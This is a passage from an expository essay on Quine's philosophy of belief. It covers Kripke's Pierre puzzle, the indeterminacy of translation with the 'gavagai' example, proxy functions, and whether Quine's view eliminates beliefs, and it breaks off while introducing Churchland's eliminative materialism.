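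Someone sympathetic to Quine will probably say that we already know all about Pierre, including which sentences he accepts, how he learned the names and which city he learned them from. If these facts don't determine whether he believes that London is pretty, perhaps nothing does. Kripke grants that we can describe Pierre completely in this way, and that the description fits Quine's preference for direct quotation, but he insists that it doesn't answer the question. He admits that he has no answer himself.

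He also warns against treating Pierre as another example of what worried Quine about translation. Quine's worry was that several incompatible interpretations all seem to get the speaker right, whereas every description of Pierre's beliefs seems to get him wrong. The puzzle therefore does not show that rival attributions can fit all the facts equally well. It does show that the principles we rely on every day can break down even when we know all the relevant facts.

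### Truth conditions that vary with context

Most philosophers of language would answer Quine's argument from purposes by comparing belief reports with "I like chocolate", which is a statement of fact even though its truth depends on who says it. Similarly, a belief report whose truth depends on the reporter's purposes may still have a definite truth condition on each occasion, and the task is to work out what that condition is.

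Crimmins and Perry's proposal of 1989, that a belief report tacitly refers to a way of thinking of the object, suggests a rule along these lines:

The sentence "A believes that b is F", said in context c, is true if and only if A has a belief that attributes F to b through the notion of b that the speakers in c have in mind.

Pierre has two notions of London, one from what he heard in France and one from his present neighbourhood. If his old friends in France ask whether he still thinks London is pretty, the answer is yes, but if his landlord asks, the answer is no. Ralph likewise has two notions of Ortcutt, so whether he believes that Ortcutt is a spy depends on whether we are asking whom he will follow down the street or whom he will propose as treasurer of the chess club.

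This also explains why all four of Kripke's options seemed wrong, since each gives one description of Pierre for all contexts. But it requires giving up disquotation as a general rule. From Pierre's assent to "Londres est jolie" we can infer only that "Pierre believes London is pretty" is true in contexts where his French notion is the relevant one.

The rule doesn't always give an answer. Often a speaker couldn't say which notion he has in mind, because it hasn't occurred to him that there are two. And if a newspaper wants to know how many residents of London think the city is pretty, knowing its purpose doesn't settle whether it should count Pierre. There really does seem to be "just no saying" in this case, though we could fairly call it a borderline one.

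Other philosophers deny that the truth condition varies at all. The Logic Museum's page on Kripke's article lists more than thirty later works on the puzzle, which show little sign of agreement. Salmón (2023), in *À Propos de Pierre*, holds that a name contributes only the thing it names, so Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that it is not. Salmón adds that Pierre even knows he believes both. He argues that a good logician can be in that position because we can take the same proposition in different ways without recognising it.

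David Lewis gave a different answer in 1981. According to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, he argued that both reports are true, yet Pierre believes neither the proposition that London is pretty nor the proposition that it is not. On this view, we can't tell what a person believes just from the words after "believes that". In *How to refrain from answering Kripke's puzzle*, Powell (2011) explores whether we can reject an answer to Kripke's question without asserting the opposite.

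These philosophers agree about everything Pierre would say or do, so they may disagree only about how the word "believes" works. If so, the puzzle is little help in deciding whether there are facts about Pierre's mind. But the rule above takes for granted that a belief can attribute something to London and that a notion can be a notion of London. It specifies how the truth of a report depends on such facts and on context, but not what makes Pierre's notion a notion of London. Context-sensitive theories therefore answer Quine's point about purposes fairly well but leave his doubts about meaning unanswered.

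### Between believing and not believing

They also don't help much with people whose dispositions are mixed, as Juliet's were. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares having a belief with having a character trait, and calls the cluster of dispositions that goes with each belief its stereotype. Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge will tend to say so, to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and to feel surprised if the beer is gone.

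Departures from the stereotype don't always count against the belief. If Joe keeps quiet about the beer because he is stingy, he still believes it is there. Schwitzgebel thinks we have to use judgement about which departures to excuse, because we can't write down a complete rule for them, any more than we can for the exceptions to most generalisations in science.

Ellen studied Spanish for four years at school. She agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet when she talks about a male anarchist, she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine. As with Juliet, the best short answer to whether she believes the rule depends on why we are asking. But Schwitzgebel doesn't think her state of mind changes with our interests, because her dispositions stay the same.

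So far this suits the context-sensitive theories, but Geraldine's case is harder for them to explain. Her teenage son Adam smokes marijuana, and she usually denies it, even to herself. But when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his excuses. We might say that her belief comes and goes, but that doesn't settle what she believes at work, when she is busy with a client's account and isn't thinking about Adam. Asking why we want to know doesn't help if we simply want to know what she thinks about her son.

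Calling her unsure doesn't help either, because someone unsure about an election feels unsure whenever she considers it, while Geraldine is confident in some moods that Adam is innocent and confident in others that he isn't. According to Schwitzgebel, once we have described all her dispositions, there is nothing more to find out.

The main rival to Schwitzgebel's account of such cases is representationalism, on which a person believes something if she has a mental representation with that content playing the right causal role. Schwitzgebel claims that representationalists can't make sense of in-between belief, but Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute this in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. One can still accept that Geraldine is an in-between case without accepting Schwitzgebel's explanation. Quine himself had remarked in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* that the boundary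 between people who believe something and people who don't quite believe it is "a vague and obscure affair".

Geraldine's case is enough to support Quine's claim that there is sometimes no saying whether someone believes something, since we can know all about her and still be unable to answer yes or no. It doesn't show that belief reports in general lack a yes-or-no answer. As Schwitzgebel notes, the stereotypes are useful only because most people fit them most of the time, and Sydney, on her way to the fridge, fits hers very well. Two people who know Geraldine well could also agree on a full description of her, including what she says to her friends and feels at two in the morning, and disagree only over whether to call it belief. In giving that description, they already assume what her words mean and what her fears are about. To show that Sydney's belief is indeterminate too, Quine would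 have to question those assumptions.

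## Does the indeterminacy of translation make beliefs indeterminate too?

Quine asks what justifies our usual assumption that we know what other people's words mean. He imagines a linguist translating a language that no outsider has ever learned, without an interpreter or a related language to help her. Her only evidence is how the speakers behave and what happens around them. Quine calls this task radical translation. He thought that two linguists could each write a translation manual that fits everything the speakers say or would say, and still translate countless sentences in conflicting ways.

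### Translating from scratch

A rabbit runs by, a man says "Gavagai", and a linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note his answers. Listening isn't enough, because people don't say everything they would agree to. If three of the man's sentences mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", he will probably say only one of them when he sees a white rabbit, and she won't learn that he would have accepted the other two.

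A linguist translating an unknown language needs to know which answer means yes. If a speaker keeps replying "Evet" or "Yok", she can repeat his own remarks back to him. He presumably agrees with what he has just said, so the word he uses more often is probably "yes". She can also answer his remarks with each word and see which one he takes more calmly. If her later translations go badly wrong, she can guess again.

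The linguist compares the stimulus meanings of sentences, which Quine defines more exactly. A stimulation is a short pattern of light striking the eyes, together with whatever reaches the other senses. It belongs to the *affirmative stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, if he would say no to the sentence after some other stimulation and then yes after this one. The *negative stimulus meaning* contains the stimulations that could change a yes to a no, and the two together make up the sentence's stimulus meaning. The linguist guesses that "Gavagai" has roughly the same stimulus meaning for the speaker she is studying as "Rabbit" has for her.

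What prompts speakers to say "Gavagai" can only roughly match what prompts the linguist to say "Rabbit". A local fly might keep close to rabbits, so that people who see it over moving grass say "Gavagai" where the linguist would say nothing. We could say that they know something about flies that she doesn't, or that the fly has become part of what the word means. Quine thought no experiment could decide between these descriptions, because experiments reveal only dispositions to say yes or no.

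Background knowledge affects people's responses to some sentences more than to others. People looking at the same thing nearly always agree about "Red", but whether they say yes to "Bachelor" when a man walks past depends on what they know about him. Quine calls a sentence an observation sentence if its stimulus meaning hardly varies from one speaker to another. The linguist can translate observation sentences with only the ordinary risk of generalising from a sample. She can also identify words for "not", "and" and "or". For example, a word means "not" if adding it to a short sentence turns a yes into a no and a no into a yes.

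### Rabbits and rabbit stages

To get much further, the linguist has to divide what she hears into words and pair these with English words or constructions. Quine calls these pairings analytical hypotheses. Together they make up a dictionary and a grammar, which she can use to translate sentences that no observation bears on directly.

The linguist can't tell from observation sentences which pairings to choose. "Gavagai" as a whole sentence matches "Rabbit", but the word might apply to rabbits, to brief stages in rabbits' lives, or to undetached parts of rabbits, such as an ear still attached to the rabbit. Wherever one of these is present, the others are too, so speakers would say yes in response to the same stimulations whichever the word applied to. Pointing doesn't help either, since anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage and a part of it.

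The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A rabbit at one o'clock is the same rabbit as it was at noon, but a different rabbit stage. But she needs the native expression for "is the same as" to ask this. Suppose she tries a likely candidate, "plim".

| What she points to | Answer | If "gavagai" means "rabbit" and "plim" means "is the same as" | If "gavagai" means "rabbit stage" and "plim" means "is a stage of the same animal as" |
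| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rabbit, at noon and at one | Yes | This is the same rabbit as that. | These are stages of the same animal. |
| Two rabbits, side by side | No | This is a different rabbit from that. | These are stages of different animals. |

Both translations make both answers correct. If she changed only her translation of "gavagai" and still translated "plim" as "is the same as", the man's first answer would be false, because he would be saying that two stages an hour apart are the same. Changing her translation of "plim" as well removes the error. Other expressions, such as plurals and number words, will need adjusting too. Quine had no doubt that someone could do this for a whole language, though he admitted he couldn't produce a real example, since that would mean translating the whole language twice.

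Translation could also be indeterminate between neighbours. We normally translate Sydney's English into our own by leaving every word as it is. Quine thought that if we were "perverse and ingenious" we could find another translation manual that gave her astonishing opinions and still fitted everything she would ever say.

What about our own words? George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains why Quine could still insist that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. For someone speaking his own language, that is a triviality. It becomes a real question only when somebody translates him, and whoever does so has to use some language whose words are not then in question. (John Searle objected that each of us just knows, from the inside, which of these things he means.)

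### From translation to belief

In section 45 of *Word and Object*, Quine moves from translation to belief in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument is this:

1. To report a speaker's belief in our own words, we have to match a sentence of ours with one that he accepts or would accept.
2. All his dispositions to speak fit several manuals of translation, and these match some of his sentences with English sentences that conflict.
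3. Nothing apart from his dispositions to speak could make one of the manuals right and the others wrong.
4. So, for those sentences, there is no fact about which English sentence is the right match.
5. So there is no fact about which of the conflicting beliefs he has.

Quine doesn't state the third premise in that passage, but he needs it, and most of his critics reject it. The first premise is less plausible for mice, which don't accept sentences.

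Darmstadter (1974), in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, derives an awkward consequence from the indeterminacy of translation. Suppose a foreigner sincerely accepts a sentence S, and two equally good manuals translate it as A, which is true, and as B, which is false. If A is a correct translation, believing S is the same belief as believing A, and by the same reasoning it is the same belief as believing B. It follows that a true belief and a false belief are the same belief. Quine took this as a reason to doubt that "which of the two does he really believe?" is a significant question, though it might seem a good reason to reject the indeterminacy of translation instead.

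Quine connected the indeterminacy of translation with Chisholm's version of Brentano's thesis, that nobody can explain words like "believes" in other terms. If we are allowed to use such words, we can easily say when "gavagai" means "rabbit". It does if the speaker is disposed to apply it to all and only the things he believes to be rabbits. Facts about his beliefs would therefore determine which translation manual is right. If we could also define belief in terms of behaviour, his behaviour would determine which manual is right, but Quine thought it could not. So if translation is indeterminate, no such definition can succeed, which is why Quine called Brentano's thesis "of a piece" with the indeterminacy of translation.

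Quine and Brentano drew opposite lessons from the irreducibility of intentional language. Brentano wanted a separate science of the mind, with its own concepts. Quine concluded that such a science would have nothing definite to describe, and wrote of "the emptiness of a science of intention". To take belief reports at face value, he argued, we have to suppose that one translation manual is objectively right although nothing the speaker is disposed to say makes it so. He saw little scientific benefit in supposing this if our only ground was that we already talk that way. Brentano would have answered that inner perception gave him a better ground.

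In 1969 the British philosopher Robert Kirk used the connection between translation and indirect quotation to argue against Quine. He argued that if our language already has indirect quotation, translation is determinate, since we can say that a translation is right when it correctly reports what the speaker said. According to Simpson, Quine accepted the connection but replied that it counts against the determinacy of indirect quotation. The connection by itself supports neither position. Someone who is surer that Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge than she is of Quine's premises can reasonably give up one of the premises.

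### Is this only the uncertainty found in physics?

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had found nothing special about meaning, because evidence never completely settles any scientific theory, including a theory of what somebody's words mean. McGinn makes the same objection in *Determinacy of Translation*, using the example of a space that is Einsteinian whenever we test it and Newtonian the rest of the time. No observation rules this out, but that gives us no reason to think there is no fact about what space is like. Peterson reports in *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* that some critics accept Quine's thesis as true but "innocent", because they take it to be ordinary scientific underdetermination in linguistics.

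Quine replied that translation adds a further uncertainty to the one in physics. In a 1970 passage that Darmstadter quotes, Quine supposes that two physical theories, A and B, both fit all possible data, and that we adopt A. We can still translate a foreigner as believing either A or B, so what the foreigner believes remains open even after we have chosen a physical theory.

But the foreigner is part of the physical world. If believing A differs physically from believing B, then a complete physical description of him will include the difference, even if it doesn't mention belief. Quine's reply works only if there is no such difference, and George explains why Quine thought there was none. If "refers to" named a hidden natural relation, as "is the father of" does, then a tie between two manuals would show only that we can't tell which things stand in that relation. Quine thought it named no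 such relation, and that saying "gavagai" refers to rabbits was just choosing a manual that pairs it with "rabbit". George observes that Quine assumes this more than he defends it. Chomsky, who thought linguists were studying real states of speakers' minds, had no reason to grant it.

A. W. Moore raises another problem for Quine in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*. He asks how we can tell that two rival biological theories disagree about the facts while two rival translation manuals don't. He argues that any answer would bring back the distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone, like "No bachelor is married", and sentences that owe their truth partly to how the world is. Quine famously rejected that distinction. His reply to Chomsky explains how translation *could* be indeterminate in a way that physics isn't, but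 he still needs an independent reason to think that it is.

### White rabbits and rabbits' ears

In 1975, the British philosopher Gareth Evans asked instead whether the odd translations fit what speakers say once we consider how words combine. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out the difficulty as a trilemma about the word "white".

Suppose "gavagai" applies to undetached parts of rabbits. If "white" applies to whatever is white, then a brown rabbit's white foot is a white gavagai. But speakers looking at this rabbit will deny that there is a white gavagai there. We might say instead that "white" applies to the parts of white rabbits, but then it wouldn't apply to white houses. If we say that it applies to the parts of anything white, the first problem returns, because the foot is itself a white thing, so its toes would count as white gavagais.

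The philosopher Jerry Fodor added another case. Nobody accepts "Something is both a rabbit and an ear", but if "rabbit" applied to rabbit parts and "ear" to ear parts, the sentence would be true, because the tip of a rabbit's ear is both. Evans also argued that translating "rabbit" in terms of rabbit stages fails for past-tense sentences such as "A rabbit was running", though Williams thinks later writers have answered his specific arguments about tense.

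Quine's 1960 account of translation suggests a reply. It doesn't require a manual to translate a word the same way everywhere, so translators can add special instructions for particular contexts. A translator could render "house" as "undetached part of a house", treat other nouns the same way, and add a rule for "white" before a noun. Under that rule, "white house" would become "undetached part of a white house", and likewise for "white rabbit" and "white foot". The brown rabbit is then no longer a problem, because none of its parts is part of a white rabbit. A similar rule could deal with "is both a rabbit and an ear".

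This makes the manual more complicated, and "white" no longer stands for a class of things in its own right. Evans thought Quine had overlooked simplicity as a constraint on theories of meaning. He also thought we should take a word to apply to the things whose boundaries its users are sensitive to, and people who say "gavagai" notice where one rabbit ends and another begins.

Quine knew that linguists prefer to pair a short word with a conspicuous whole object, and he had no complaint as long as nobody mistook this preference for a law about how people speak. Yet in physics he regarded simplicity as a reason to accept a theory as true. If simplicity is merely a convenience in translation, that must be because there is no truth about meaning for the simpler manual to capture. He and Chomsky disagreed about whether there is such a truth.

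Evans admitted at the end of his paper that he had only found problems with some plausible theories of Quine's kind, and hadn't shown that every such theory must fail. Williams responds by constructing three detailed theories for a large fragment of English. In one, "rabbit" applies to whole rabbits, extended in time as well as space. In another it applies to momentary slices of rabbits, and in the third to their smallest parts.

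One way of changing what words refer to avoids the trilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that Quine came to rely on proxy functions. A proxy function pairs each object with another object, and we then reinterpret every word to match. Suppose we pair each physical object with its complement, which is everything in space and time except that object. "Flopsy" now refers to everything except Flopsy, and "is white" applies to the complements of white things. "Flopsy is white" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before. "White rabbit" likewise applies to the complements of white rabbits and to nothing else. Since different objects have different complements, nothing is the complement of both a rabbit and an ear.

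Complements create a different problem if a word must be causally connected, in the right way, with what it refers to. "Flopsy" could then hardly refer to everything except the animal that people are looking at when they use it. Rabbit stages and rabbit parts don't have this problem, as Williams notes, because whatever is causally related to a rabbit is usually also causally related to its stages and parts. So Quine can choose complements and reject causal constraints on reference, or choose stages and parts and accept a more complicated grammar.

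### Behaviourism and the brain

Simpson quotes Quine as saying that he was as much a behaviourist as anyone in his right mind could be. Quine's critics think this behaviourism is the problem. If behaviour fits several translation manuals, they suggest, perhaps there is more to meaning than behaviour.

In a passage that George quotes, Quine says that there is "nothing in linguistic meaning beyond what is to be gleaned from overt ..." in circumstances that others can observe. His reason is that we learn our words from people who can see what we are looking at and hear what we say, but can't see into our heads. It doesn't follow that we learn only what they can observe. If children are born inclined to name whole objects, they could all come to mean rabbits by "rabbit", even though nothing they heard ruled out rabbit stages. Quine also doesn't need behaviourism to study language scientifically.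 Yoes calls it an obvious way to carry out Quine's naturalism, but not the only one.

George has a different worry, that Quine never managed to specify the behaviour he was talking about. The linguist's evidence consists of answers that express assent or dissent. But "yes" doesn't always express assent, since people also say it sarcastically or to get rid of a nuisance. Assent can't be a private act of agreement, because Quine wanted evidence that anyone could observe. He once suggested identifying it with activity in the muscles, including those we use in speech, but we don't normally observe muscle fibres when we talk to people. And if the linguist has to decide whether a speaker means what he says, she is already attributing beliefs to him.

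Quine thought a disposition to say yes or no was some condition of the nerves. He also considered the objection that a bilingual must know which translations are right, because a foreign sentence and its English equivalent correspond to the same state of her brain. He was willing to grant that there is such a state, but he said it would show only that she has her own translation manual, stored in her nerves. Another bilingual could have a conflicting manual, and the two would still speak each language in exactly the same way and differ only when they translated.

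Darmstadter thinks they would differ in other ways too. He treats beliefs as states of the brain and assumes that we predict what people will do partly from the sentences they accept. Suppose one bilingual hears another accept a foreign sentence, translates it by her own manual and expects him to accept the English result. If he uses a different manual, he may not accept it, and she will then be wrong about what he accepts in English and probably about what he will do. Darmstadter concludes that a community of bilinguals would tend to settle on a single manual, and that once it had, the question of what a foreigner believes would be significant.

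This is a good reason for bilinguals to agree on a manual, but either manual would do. Darmstadter himself says that before the bilinguals agree, neither translation is the real one, and that the difficulty doesn't arise in predicting someone who speaks only one language. So his argument doesn't establish what such a person believed before there were any bilinguals.

Refuting Quine would require a physical difference between someone who means rabbits and someone who means rabbit stages, even if the two would always say the same things. As Moore points out, this difference needn't give us a physical definition of "refers". But we would need some reason to count it as a difference in meaning and not just in how their brains are wired.

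Suppose people's use of "gavagai" depends on a brain mechanism that keeps track of an animal while it passes behind a bush. That looks like evidence that the word applies to rabbits, but a defender of the rival manual could say that the mechanism keeps track of which stages belong to the same animal. To rule this out, we would need a theory of why such a mechanism makes a word refer to rabbits rather than their stages. Quine didn't prove that such a theory is impossible. If there is one, his third premise is false, and his linguist has found only a limit on what we can learn by asking questions.

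### Single words or whole sentences?

Rabbits, rabbit stages, rabbit parts and rabbit complements are different candidates for what a single word refers to. Replacing one with another needn't change whether a whole sentence is true. Quine also claimed that two translation manuals could both fit all the evidence and yet give translations of the same sentence that differ in truth value.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine later thought proxy functions gave a "trivial proof" that reference is indeterminate, but in some late works he called the claim that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate a "conjecture". Nobody has a natural example of indeterminacy in translating whole sentences, since an example would involve two complete translations of a language.

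Quine offered an argument for the indeterminacy of translation in 1970. If two theories of the world can fit all possible observations, it seems we could attribute either of them to a foreign speaker. But a translator has to preserve the links among the speaker's sentences, such as when people who accept one usually accept another, as well as the links between sentences and observations. Two theories that agree about every observation may still connect their sentences in different ways, and then only one of them will match the way the speaker reasons.

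The consequences for belief depend on whether indeterminacy affects only the reference of words or also the meaning of whole sentences. If only reference is indeterminate, the man believes there is a rabbit in front of him according to one translation manual, and a stage of a rabbit according to the other. These beliefs are true in the same circumstances and explain the same behaviour, so both interpreters will expect him to reach for his bow, even though it may be indeterminate what he is thinking *about*. Davidson accepted a milder indeterminacy of roughly this kind. To show that there is no fact about which of two *conflicting* beliefs someone has, Quine needs the claim that the meaning of whole sentences is indeterminate, which he could support only by conjecture.

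In one of Quine's examples, everyone in a community accepts a certain sentence, and nothing they are likely to see would make them give it up. The simplest manual translates it as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". A translator who finds this too strange could complicate the manual so that the sentence comes out as a platitude. The people then have a remarkable belief according to one manual and an ordinary one according to the other. Quine thought the strangeness of the belief was itself a reason to suspect the translation. When foreigners turn out to think much as we do, he wasn't sure it even makes sense to ask how much of the agreement is real and how much comes from clever translation. Still, the two manuals in this example aren't equally good, since one is simpler, and there may be further evidence in how people argue about the sentence and how they treat rabbits.

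The room for disagreement also varies from sentence to sentence. Bostrom's *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy is in one sense a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high. Quine holds that it is lowest for observation sentences and highest for theoretical ones such as "Neutrinos lack mass", which we could hardly translate into the jungle language without inventing words. "There's beer in the fridge" is close to the observational end, at least for someone who can see into the fridge. A perverse translator might say that Sydney's thought is about stages of beer, but he would still expect to find her at the fridge.

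## Does Quine's view do away with beliefs?

In section 45 of *Word and Object*, Quine says that he wouldn't give up the everyday use of sentences with non-extensional contexts, such as attributions of belief, and he doesn't claim that we could manage without them in practice. But on the same page he writes that when we are "limning the true and ultimate structure of reality" we should leave out propositional attitudes and describe only how organisms are built and how they behave. This passage makes it easy to take him for an eliminativist, and some readers conclude that, for Quine, no sentence with a non-extensional context can be objectively true or false.

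### Two languages for two purposes

Quine made a recommendation about what he called canonical notation, a simplified language for stating theories. It has predicates such as "is a rabbit", variables such as "x", the quantifiers "everything" and "something", and truth functions such as "not", "and" and "if". In this notation "All rabbits are animals" becomes "Everything x is such that if x is a rabbit, x is an animal".

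The truth of a sentence built with a truth function depends only on whether its parts are true. "Cicero denounced Catiline and whales are mammals" is true because both halves are. "Tom believes that" is not a truth function, since Tom may believe one of these truths and not the other. So the strict version of the notation excludes "believes that".

Quine recommended the strict version for describing what the world is ultimately like, and usually for stating the basic laws of a science. He thought we could often keep "believes that" when we only want to clear up a verbal confusion or check whether a conclusion follows. He called this a double standard. In 1960 he was inclined to treat everything after "Tom" in "Tom believes that Cicero denounced Catiline" as one long predicate, like "is tall", so that we needn't suppose there is a proposition for Tom to be related to.

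A sentence can be true even though the strict notation excludes it. The notation also leaves out tenses and words like "I" and "now", but Quine never doubted that people who say "I have a headache" are often telling the truth. *Pursuit of Truth* says that such an utterance is true if and only if the speaker has a headache at the time. Quine treated some belief reports similarly, holding that "He believes there is a rabbit there" is as factual as any statement about behaviour. He still kept it out of the strict notation, because we no longer need a sentence once we can paraphrase it.

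Quine claimed that if we can describe a real feature of the world, we can describe it in the strict notation. A non-extensional sentence may therefore be true, but we should be able to state in extensional terms whatever makes it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he thought words like "belief" were unfit for serious science, but not meaningless. It adds that he counted psychology and history as sciences, which makes the policy harder to follow than it sounds, since historians can hardly avoid mentioning what people believed or wanted.

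### Does logic decide what is real?

Quine had two separate grounds for this policy, which Decock (2010) distinguishes in *Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics* while tracing Quine's hostility to meanings and propositions. The older one comes from logic. Quine had already replaced attributes with classes in his 1932 doctoral thesis, and he later defended the change by pointing out that two classes are the same if they have the same members, whereas nobody has a clear test for when two attributes are the same. In *Word and Object* he added an argument from the indeterminacy of translation. Applied to belief reports, the first argument is that they don't fit the notation of logic, and the second is that there may be no fact for them to state.

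The complaint from logic applies to much more than talk about minds. Suppose a bridge collapsed because a bolt sheared, and the mayor happened to sneeze at the same moment. "The bolt sheared" and "the mayor sneezed" are both true, but it is false that the bridge collapsed because the mayor sneezed. So "because" isn't a truth function, and Quine's logic can't analyse how it joins sentences. He therefore excludes it too, even though swapping two names for the same thing is usually harmless after "because", unlike after "believes that". If the bolt is the part that the inspector photographed, then the bridge collapsed because the part that the inspector photographed sheared.

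Quine accepted this consequence, remarking that the more austere sciences record which things happen together without mentioning causes. But an engineer's finding about why a bridge fell is about as objective as a finding can be. If the logical complaint showed that belief reports state no facts, it would show the same about the engineer's finding.

Quine had a better reason for distrusting sentences about what would have happened. In an example he adapted from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, one person says that if Caesar were in command he would use the atom bomb, and another says that he would use catapults. Who is right depends on whether we imagine Caesar with modern weapons or his own, and that depends on the point the speaker is making. Quine thought that belief reports depend on the speaker's purpose in the same way.

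Most conditionals of this kind aren't so loose. A sugar lump that nobody ever puts in water is still soluble, which seems to mean that it would dissolve if somebody did. Quine's explanation was that a theory of the sugar's hidden structure tells us what to hold fixed. He was willing to accept "soluble" as a predicate, and he sketched a paraphrase of it:

x is soluble if and only if ∃y (x and y are alike in molecular structure, and y dissolves).

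On this account, the dry sugar lump is soluble because it has the same kind of structure as lumps that do dissolve at some time. Quine excluded the general construction "if it were so, it would be so", but he accepted particular predicates one at a time if they were useful enough. He thought some cases were better than others, but he saw no sharp boundary between the sugar lump and Caesar.

Quine's notation doesn't limit which predicates we start with, so we could admit beliefs in the same way, by adding "believes-there-is-beer-in-the-fridge" as a single predicate. But we would need a separate predicate for each belief, and nothing in the notation would connect Sydney's belief about beer in the fridge with her belief about milk in the fridge.

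Quotation avoids this problem. "Tom believes 'Cicero denounced Catiline'" relates Tom to a string of letters. "Tully denounced Catiline" is a different string, so we can refuse to infer that Tom believes it without refusing to swap two names for one thing. We can do without quotation marks by spelling the sentence out, with a name for each letter and a sign meaning "followed by". Quine had considered a version of this in 1960. He worried that the same string might mean something else in another language, and suggested adding "in my sense" to the report.

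In *Pursuit of Truth* Quine adopted the quotational treatment and concluded that a single logical language could include both belief reports and natural science. He excluded reports like the troublesome one about Ralph, which says that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. If we put "x is a spy" in quotation marks, the "x" becomes only a letter and is no longer connected to "there is someone".

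So the argument from extensionality against belief fails, and Quine himself showed how to answer it. Quotation captures the logic of "Tom believes", but it doesn't settle which sentences Tom believes or whether there is always a fact of the matter.

### Was the author of the *Iliad* blind?

Quine (1980), in *Science and Sensibilia*, a series of lectures at Stanford, took up the question of fact using the example of the belief that the author of the *Iliad* was blind. The sentence makes sense, and a person may be disposed to say yes to it when asked. This disposition is a physical state of the nerves, but it isn't the belief, because people can say yes without believing and believe without saying so. Very little other behaviour goes with this belief, and Quine found it hard to imagine what the neural difference between believers and everyone else would be. Saying that believers differ in having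 the belief assumes what is in question.

Quine compared mental states to diseases. A doctor can recognise a disease by its symptoms before anyone has found the germ, and we can recognise a mental state by a person's behaviour before anyone understands the nerves. But doctors also used to diagnose "the vapours", and those cases turned out to have no single mechanism behind them. The same may be true of some of the beliefs we ascribe. Verhaegh points out in *Mental States are like Diseases* that this behaviourism is modest, since Quine rejected the demand that every mental term have a complete behavioural test and asked only for enough of a connection with behaviour to keep our use of the terms under control.

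Quine then proposed that a supposed mental state counts as physically genuine if some physiological description picks it out, even if nobody ever writes the description down.

Quine noticed that the requirement to specify a belief without using mental words is too easy to satisfy. For example, one could take every period of anyone's life during which that person believed that the author of the *Iliad* was blind, describe each period in enough physiological detail to distinguish it from all others, and join the descriptions with "or". The result would be enormously long but finite, and it would pick out exactly the periods of belief. Quine therefore required the description to be reasonably short.

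That requirement seems too strict, since chairs would also fail it. A more serious problem is that we can compile the long description only if there is already a fact about which periods to include. Someone who doubts there is such a fact won't be persuaded by the description, whatever its length.

Quine also chose a belief that makes almost no difference to most people's lives. A classicist who has defended Homer's blindness in print, and who winces when a film shows Homer reading, has many of the dispositions we would expect of a believer. If someone has thought about it only once, in a pub quiz, there may be no clear answer to whether they believe Homer was blind. Such cases are a good reason to doubt some attributions of belief, but Sydney's belief about the beer has far more to do with how she behaves.

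### Physical events in mental groups

By the time of *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine had accepted Davidson's anomalous monism, the doctrine that each mental event is a physical event but no strict laws connect mental kinds of event with physical kinds. Quine explains the idea with perceptions of rain. Tom may notice that it is raining by seeing drops on the window or by hearing them on the roof. Each time, a neurologist who knew enough could completely describe what happens in his nervous system. Quine was sure that these events have some neural feature in common, since Tom learned to use one sentence for all of them, but he thought this feature might be too complicated to describe in practice. He ruled out a neural description that covered everybody's perceptions of rain, because people's nervous systems differ too much.

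Quine said much the same about belief. If Sydney and Ahmed both believe that the earth rotates, Sydney is in one physical state and Ahmed in another. But physical science doesn't give us the classification of both states as the belief that the earth rotates. He calls such classifications "irreducibly mental ways of grouping physical states and events".

This is far from denying that there are beliefs. Quine now called mental predicates indispensable to the social sciences and everyday life, and referred his readers to Dennett and Davidson. He also thought we could never have learned to speak without some grasp of what others perceive. To teach Tom the sentence "It's raining", Martha has to encourage him when he notices the rain and discourage him when he doesn't, so she needs some idea of what he perceives. Quine concluded that talk of what others perceive must be about as old as language.

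Quine thought that mental predicates are vague and don't connect usefully with the laws of natural science. He held that individual beliefs are real states of the nervous system, except where they "fade out into irreality altogether", and he suspected that some do. In *From Stimulus to Science* (1995), he still placed belief reports outside science, though he thought them useful. In a review of that book, *Willard Van Orman Quine, From Stimulus to Science*, Legg reports that Quine took the physicalist to be committed to a distinctive mechanism, or a set of alternative ones, behind every sensation and emotion, which is more than he expected for beliefs.

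Even in 1960 Quine saw little point in asking whether a physicalist abolishes mental states or explains them. Physicists tell us that a table is a swarm of molecules. We can say that they have discovered what tables are, or that they have replaced tables with molecules, and Quine thought it made no real difference which we say. He thought the same about the discovery that anger is a state of the body.

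Identifying a mental state with a nervous state may be satisfactory for anger, but beliefs have contents, and we can't learn what a man believes just by identifying the nervous state behind his "Gavagai". Quine could therefore accept Davidson's doctrine that each mental event is a physical event without giving up the indeterminacy of translation. Between 1960 and the 1990s he dropped his logical objection to most belief reports, but he still doubted that there is always a fact about what someone believes.

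### Belief as a failed theory

Eliminative materialists do hold that there are no beliefs. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) argued that folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, is "a radically false theory". He expected neuroscience to displace it, and thought we might one day understand one another and even ourselves in neuroscientific terms.

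Churchland starts from the idea that folk psychology is a theory, much as in Sellars's story, where our ancestors supposed that speech has inner causes. If they came up with the idea of belief by theorising, their theory may be a bad one. Churchland complains that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness, that it has hardly progressed since the ancient Greeks, and that it doesn't fit with the rest of our scientific knowledge of human beings.

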